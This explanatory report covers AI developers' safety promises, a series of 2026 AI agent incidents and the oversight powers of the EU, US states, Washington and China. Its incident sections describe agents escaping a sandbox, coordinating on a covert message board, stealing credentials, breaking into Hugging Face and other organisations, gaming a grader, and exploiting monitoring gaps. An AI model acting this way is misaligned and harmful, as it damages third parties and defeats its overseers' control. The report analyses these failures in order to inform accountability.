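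Outside attention may explain some of the differences between companies that cost does not. Journalists, researchers and recruits watch Anthropic, OpenAI and Google closely, and these companies do relatively well at publishing frameworks and test results. Far fewer people ask Apple about its AI safety policy. But the companies that get the most attention also have the most safety staff, so it is unclear from these examples which matters more.

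The White House accord allows a fairer test of the cynical explanation, that companies keep only the promises that are easy to keep, because we can judge in advance how hard each promise will be to keep. If we judged afterwards, we could call any kept promise easy, which would make the explanation true by definition. Hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size, so if the explanation is right, all six will do it by 31 December. They will then ignore the auditor, or find a more agreeable one, when following the advice would delay an important model by months. If several companies accept such a delay while their rivals go ahead, the explanation is wrong.

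## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about control

A company can keep its safety promises only if it controls its AI models. In 2026 several developers found that their AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) had got into other organisations' systems. The best-documented case is the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later published a chronological account of the attack and let outside researchers study its records.

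### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. To see the most they could do, it switched off some of their safeguards and ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct internet access. But the agents got out through a service that many of them shared for getting software packages.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes how the problem developed. During a training run on 12 May, an agent that could not find a file left a note on the shared service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service worked as a message board. By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in the service to reach the internet. At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access.

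On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test and saw that the agents were exchanging messages, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service, and investigators found that the agents had gained administrator privileges on it. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the flaws it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

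According to OpenAI, some staff had seen the message board in May and June, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about it or understand its importance. The company had the information it needed to keep the tests switched off, but it had not reached the people who made that decision.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins left exposed online and shared them on a new message board. The next day agents combined stolen logins with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from a foothold in one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had also copied four private code repositories and some private data.

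METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The agents on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

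Most of these agents had tasks that nobody may be able to complete. No OpenAI model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Compared with the other 700 tasks, an unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up. OpenAI can remove impossible tasks from its tests, but customers will also ask agents for things that can't be done.

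OpenAI describes the attack as a search for answers to the test. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated grader worked so they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce the answers but expected the grader to check how they had got them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had built no such check.

METR found that the agents joined the attack even though they noted in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Training had made such behaviour more likely. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program broke the rules to copy it, and the training system rewarded the agent. OpenAI discovered only after the attack, when it searched the records, that improper probing of this sort had increased during training.

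### Who noticed first

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a worried customer wanting to know whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July for a different reason. Agents in its tests, some of them running on another unreleased model, had gained administrator access to part of its research systems. Staff investigating this found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the logins after the break-in, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

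The victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. A less capable victim might not have noticed the attack, and OpenAI would then have had one less clue to what its agents had done.

### What OpenAI could still stop

OpenAI still decided who could use the model that drove the attack, and only a few of its researchers used it. But OpenAI had lost control of how the model behaved.

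OpenAI could still stop the agents, but stopping all of them took days. Early on 20 July, staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down the message board. OpenAI ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. Four days later, it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the episode a "significant loss of control." Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* also reports that a United Nations scientific panel defines the term as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents in July. Whether it could reliably stop them is more debatable. Its off switch worked once somebody decided to use it, but a switch only helps if the people in charge know they need it, and OpenAI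 had missed earlier chances to use it.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to cover training and testing. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But people had already received alarms on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests had continued or resumed afterwards.

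The new rule for responding to alarms may therefore matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system finding serious misbehaviour. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. A response within an hour is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes 13 hours. It is unclear whether tired staff will follow the rule at night when pausing would ruin an expensive experiment.

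Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for much of this. Three researchers spent six days at its offices, but their assignment did not include how it had handled the warnings or whether its repairs worked. OpenAI chose the dates they examined and could remove non-public information, although METR says its report notes any omission important to its conclusions. METR also admits to worrying that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Still, OpenAI's account of the missed warnings is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company.

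### The other incidents

The Australian case took much longer to come out. In June an OpenAI agent got into a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew by August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. According to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), the agent read non-public files and wrote others to an internal government server, and Australia began a forensic investigation.

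| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the victim knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September, from OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by itself |
| Escape from a training run | 20 September | 20 September | No break-in reported |

Australia didn't know about the intrusion for between 72 and 101 days, depending on when in June the agent got in. OpenAI knew for at least ten of those days. A company needs some time to check what happened before it alarms a government, but the victim can't look for damage or change its passwords until it is told. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the stolen logins, so it could move quickly when it needed the victim's help.

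Other developers had similar trouble. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest breach took at least three months to become public. Anthropic later added a fourth case, and Meta disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment. Google's Gemini agents took part in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*.

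There were almost certainly more incidents than these. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. After July, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to a Reuters report of 1 October quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Unauthorised activity can be much less serious than a break-in, so the figure isn't a count of attacks, but it does show that OpenAI had failed to notice or report a lot of what its agents were doing at the time.

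OpenAI appears most often in this record partly because it has searched its old logs and published the most. Companies that report less can look safer, as can laboratories that report fewer accidents.

### What a rate from tests can tell us

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI models, carried out 122 deliberate test runs. Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of them, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from 4.5% to 14%.

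The 8% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary uses go wrong in this way, just as crash tests don't measure how often drivers hit walls. Testers choose situations that might bring out bad behaviour, and they often switch safeguards off to see what a model would do without them.

OpenAI repeated its hacking tests with the software and instructions that surround a model in its products, and found that these safeguards could reduce the model's tendency to break into forbidden systems by a factor of more than 100. These are early results from a company with an interest in them. If a 100-fold reduction also applied to the institute's figure, the rate would drop from 8% to about 0.08%, and a million equally difficult runs would still produce about 800 incidents. The real rate is probably lower, because most ordinary tasks are easier and give an agent no reason to hack anything.

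The 700 attackers can't be used to estimate a rate either, because they recruited one another. The attack might not have happened if no agent had started the message board, and it might have drawn in thousands if sending messages had been slightly easier.

Some anecdotal evidence comes from ordinary use. Meta employees found that the company's AI agent, Muse, had read private messages in the Signal app without their permission, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Meta called these isolated incidents. NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, said that two of xAI's agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into its employees' accounts and failed each time. One agent's owner had told it four times not to act on its own.

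A low rate in ordinary use would be good news for customers, but it would not show that developers control their most dangerous models. Companies regularly run unreleased models without the safeguards that customers get, to find out what the models can do. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release.

### Brakes before and after harm

The same events can be read as a success. Developers discovered that their models were misbehaving, told the public, stopped work and fixed the problems, much as the aviation industry does after an accident. OpenAI says its stricter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." But California, one of a dozen states suing OpenAI, accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without proper oversight.

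A lot depends on when OpenAI used its brakes:

| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests, until 7 July | Agents crashed the shared service | Before the attack, but OpenAI resumed too soon |
| Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | The attack on Hugging Face | After the harm |
| Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | An agent escaped onto the internet | After the escape |
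| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Before release |

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it planned to release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its largest planned run would stay on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). These pauses may have prevented a second attack, but they came too late to protect Hugging Face.

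OpenAI restricted its agents' internet connections after July, but on 20 September a configuration error let a model in training contact another company's chatbot. OpenAI noticed and paused training of its most capable models. It detected this problem much faster than in July, when it took nine days to link its agents to a major attack. But the sandbox had failed again, two months after the company set out to strengthen it.

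GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a safeguard that worked in time. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, and OpenAI shelved its planned October release, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still cited the model as one the company had held back. OpenAI gave up revenue while competing closely with rivals, which counts against the cynical view that companies keep only promises that are easy to keep. Holding back a release protects the public from a product, but it would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during testing.

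### Since the September pause

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after a September pause of at most 11 days, and announced this on 23 October, according to its statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). For three weeks, the public did not know that the most capable models were in training again.

OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access, having them practise on stored copies of web pages instead. Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the new defences. The agents found weaknesses in "almost every one" of the services that still had some outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says that none of the weaknesses gave the agents an easy route to the internet that they could have hidden from its monitors, and that it has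 since fixed them.

Outside checks have not caught up with OpenAI's fixes. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that an earlier pilot review had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

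OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases before training continues. These are structured arguments, with evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI ability can bring unexpected behaviour. The company both writes these arguments and decides whether they are good enough. It has promised to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access," but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it did not explain what those safeguards would look like.

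On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another incident. A few weeks earlier, one of its agents had written programs that would secretly copy outgoing email to someone not authorised to see it. The agent never ran them and sent nothing. OpenAI was not sure of the cause, but suspected that the behaviour came from a safeguard, training meant to help its models resist malicious instructions.

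## What governments can require of AI developers

A company that drops a voluntary promise usually pays no penalty, but one that breaks a law may have to. How much a law adds depends on whether a public authority can see inside a company, stop a model and punish a breach, and on whether it has ever used those powers. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Authority | Can it see inside? | Can it stop a model? | Can it punish a breach? | Has it done so? |
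|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, including by testing models | Yes, within the EU | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | It has demanded information but announced no fine or recall |
| California | Partly, through developers' reports | No | Up to $1 million per violation | No fine is publicly known |
| New York | Partly, from 1 January 2027 | No | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Its law is not yet in force |
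| US federal government | By subpoena, or if the developer agrees | It has no general power over AI models | Only under older laws | The Federal Trade Commission has issued subpoenas |
| China | Yes, for services open to the public | Yes | Yes, including by suspending a service | It has removed thousands of AI products |

### Europe's powers

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission enforces this part of the law through its AI Office. Every provider has to keep technical documents and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

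These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now act in steps:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are insufficient, or it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself and ask for access to the source code.
3. It can tell the provider to comply with the law or reduce a risk.
4. It can restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

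The EU can fine an AI developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Suppose that developer could earn an extra €1 billion by releasing a model without proper tests, and had a 50% chance of receiving the maximum fine. Its expected fine would be €300 million, leaving an expected gain of €700 million from breaking the law.

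Losing European customers could cost far more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

A recall would not retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models that nobody outside the company can use. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but Arab 48 reported in October that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If the exemption covers models that a company never plans to release, the Commission could not have used the Act to stop the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

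### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

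After OpenAI's agents reached more outside systems, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

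A request for information is a modest step, but the lack of a fine by December 2026, after only four months, is weak evidence about how strict the Commission will be. The first large fine under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, was €50 million against Google, and it came about eight months after the law took effect in May 2018.

Outsiders can help the Commission find breaches, but most cannot do so through its public complaints tool, which Help Net Security says excludes complaints about general-purpose models. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel, and people with inside knowledge can report anonymously. The anonymous channel may matter most, because staff at OpenAI saw its agents' message board weeks before the company's leaders understood the problem.

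The EU has also delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. The public never sees these summaries. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

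Only California's attorney general can seek a fine, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much every 26 minutes. The fine alone would deter very little, though a public finding that a company had broken the law could drive away customers and recruits.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident," but the law defines these incidents so narrowly that it can miss near misses that would warn of a disaster. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. OpenAI might have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that showed a higher risk of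 catastrophe.

Enforcing a company's own framework also means arguing about how to interpret it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

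Two narrower California laws took effect on the same day as SB 53. One requires developers to describe their training data, and the other requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the governor's amendments, it closely resembles SB 53, but developers will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a dedicated state office will oversee them. Neither law requires an outside audit. Illinois will require one, but not until 2028, and developers could release and replace several generations of models before then.

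### What Washington can order

The United States still has no general federal law on frontier AI. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licences or approval. The order also does not direct officials to test models for dangers during that time.

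The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, but it has no power to block a release. The June order gives the institute only a consultative role, and Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether its testing would be connected to the new access scheme.

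Washington can also restrict AI in other ways. In a July commentary that Tanner and colleagues list, Kerry criticised the administration's "embargo" on Anthropic's latest models, which he thought had damaged its own hopes of exporting American AI. The government also decides which advanced chips companies may sell to China. In a memorandum signed in June, Trump told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The government's power as a customer can therefore weaken safeguards as well as strengthen them.

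The FRONTIER Act, a House bill for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, is the closest thing to a national safety law. Its July version would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January, because bills expire when a new Congress meets.

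Democrats will have a majority in both houses of Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation is unclear and that states may move faster. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposes even a three-year limit on state action. Keith (2026) quotes him in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

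Federal pressure on the states may already have had some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's complaint that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

### When a broken promise is illegal

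The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company over a safety promise even without an AI law, because it enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm.

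Suppose an AI company advertises that independent experts test every model before release, but it skips the tests. If customers chose its product partly because of that claim, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive without proving that the untested model had hurt anyone.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. In October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The agency would need this information to compare the companies' claims with their conduct. Keith (2026) wrote in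 *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, as of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

States have similar laws of their own, and Engadget reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under them in October.

Facebook's case shows how slowly this remedy can work. In 2012 the company settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises to users, accepting an order to stop but paying no fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court also limited the agency's power to recover consumers' money through the courts.

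The remedy has other limits:

- It protects consumers, but not the other people AI might harm.
- A vague promise, such as Anthropic's that it "would strongly consider pausing," is hard to break.
- A company can usually withdraw a promise openly and then act differently without deceiving anyone.
- A company that promises nothing cannot break its word, so the FTC would have to prove that its conduct was unfair.

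How hard the FTC will press is also somewhat uncertain. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said companies should be liable for harm their products cause, and gave the example of someone telling a tool to do something. OpenAI's agents did things nobody had told them to do, which is a harder case. The Indian Express notes that under Ferguson the agency has mostly aligned itself with Trump's priorities. In July the FTC also proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could override some state AI laws.

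### China's duties on developers

China regulates AI mainly through the services companies offer to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can ask how the company trained the model and on what data, and can order the company to suspend the service.

Chinese authorities have used these powers far more than Western governments have used theirs. They have registered hundreds of AI services and said in June 2025 that one campaign had removed more than 3,500 AI products.

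But these rules are mostly about content. A Chinese technical standard published in 2024 calls for companies to test a model with questions it should refuse, many of them political, and for the model to refuse at least 95% of them. This test does not show whether the model would hack a hospital. The 2023 rules also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so an accident like the one at Hugging Face could happen in a Chinese laboratory without breaking them. China has the most control over the content that AI products give the public, but this is weak evidence that its safeguards against catastrophe are good.

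### The US–China dialogue

No national authority can inspect a foreign rival's most secret models, so governments need to cooperate on some dangers. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

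US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff the warning channel and what would happen after an alert.

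Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI system should start a major operation by itself, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a November 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

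So far the dialogue has produced statements of principle and a plan for a hotline. Public reports don't establish whether the hotline works. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind, so the US government may have nothing to share with China unless a company volunteers the information.

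Even a working channel would only carry warnings. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most the US and China could achieve, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

### Who does the checking

Legal powers are worth little without people who can use them. The official figures are hard to compare, because each covers something different, and all of them predate the incidents of 2026:

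| Body | Staff | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125, including lawyers and policy staff | About €9 million for one contract to help with safety testing | A legal right |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million a year | Voluntary |
| US testing institute (CAISI) | No comparable official figure | Up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year | Voluntary agreements |

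The AI Office's 125 people handle far more than dangerous models, and these figures don't make clear its total budget for model safety or how many people can test a model. The American institute seems to be the smallest. OpenAI's president and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's main political fund, two and a half times what Congress allowed the institute for that year.

Developers also have far more computing power. Britain's public Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 advanced chips, which many researchers share. OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million comparable chips at the end of 2025, more than 300 times as many. Testing a model takes much less computing power than training one, so evaluators don't need as much as developers. But they need enough to run long tests with thousands of agents, because the July attack began with a group of agents.

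The European Union has the right to inspect AI models but is still building the means to do so. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is setting up its own secure environments so that it does not have to rely on what companies tell it. The British institute has skilled testers and has already produced useful results, including on how often agents take unsanctioned actions online. But it has no legal right to access models, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating without breaking any law.

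### New laws, company-written rules

Oversight of AI has grown quickly compared with oversight of other technologies. At the start of 2023, no Western government had a law in force aimed at the most capable models. By December 2026, the EU could recall a model, California could fine a developer for ignoring its own safety framework, and similar rules were about to take effect in New York. Aviation regulators took decades to acquire comparable powers.

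However, the companies write many of the rules themselves. SB 53 lists the subjects a safety framework must cover but doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, and the law doesn't prohibit such a change.

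California's law gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. One developer might promise to stop training if a test goes badly, while another promises to "consider appropriate measures." If both get a bad result and carry on, only the first has clearly broken the law. The second took the same risk, but the attorney general is unlikely to penalize it.

Europe's law is stronger on this point because the Commission can decide that a company's precautions are inadequate. But the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the law, lets companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk. Uuk describes an open letter, supported by Stuart Russell among others, in which three policy groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check what companies report, such as how much computing power they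 used and how their models did in tests.

These laws still make the companies' promises more useful. A company that must publish and follow a framework will find it harder to ignore the framework without anyone noticing, and it can be fined for making false statements about it. But neither California nor the EU has set a numerical limit on the chance of a catastrophe from AI, as aviation regulators have for new aircraft.
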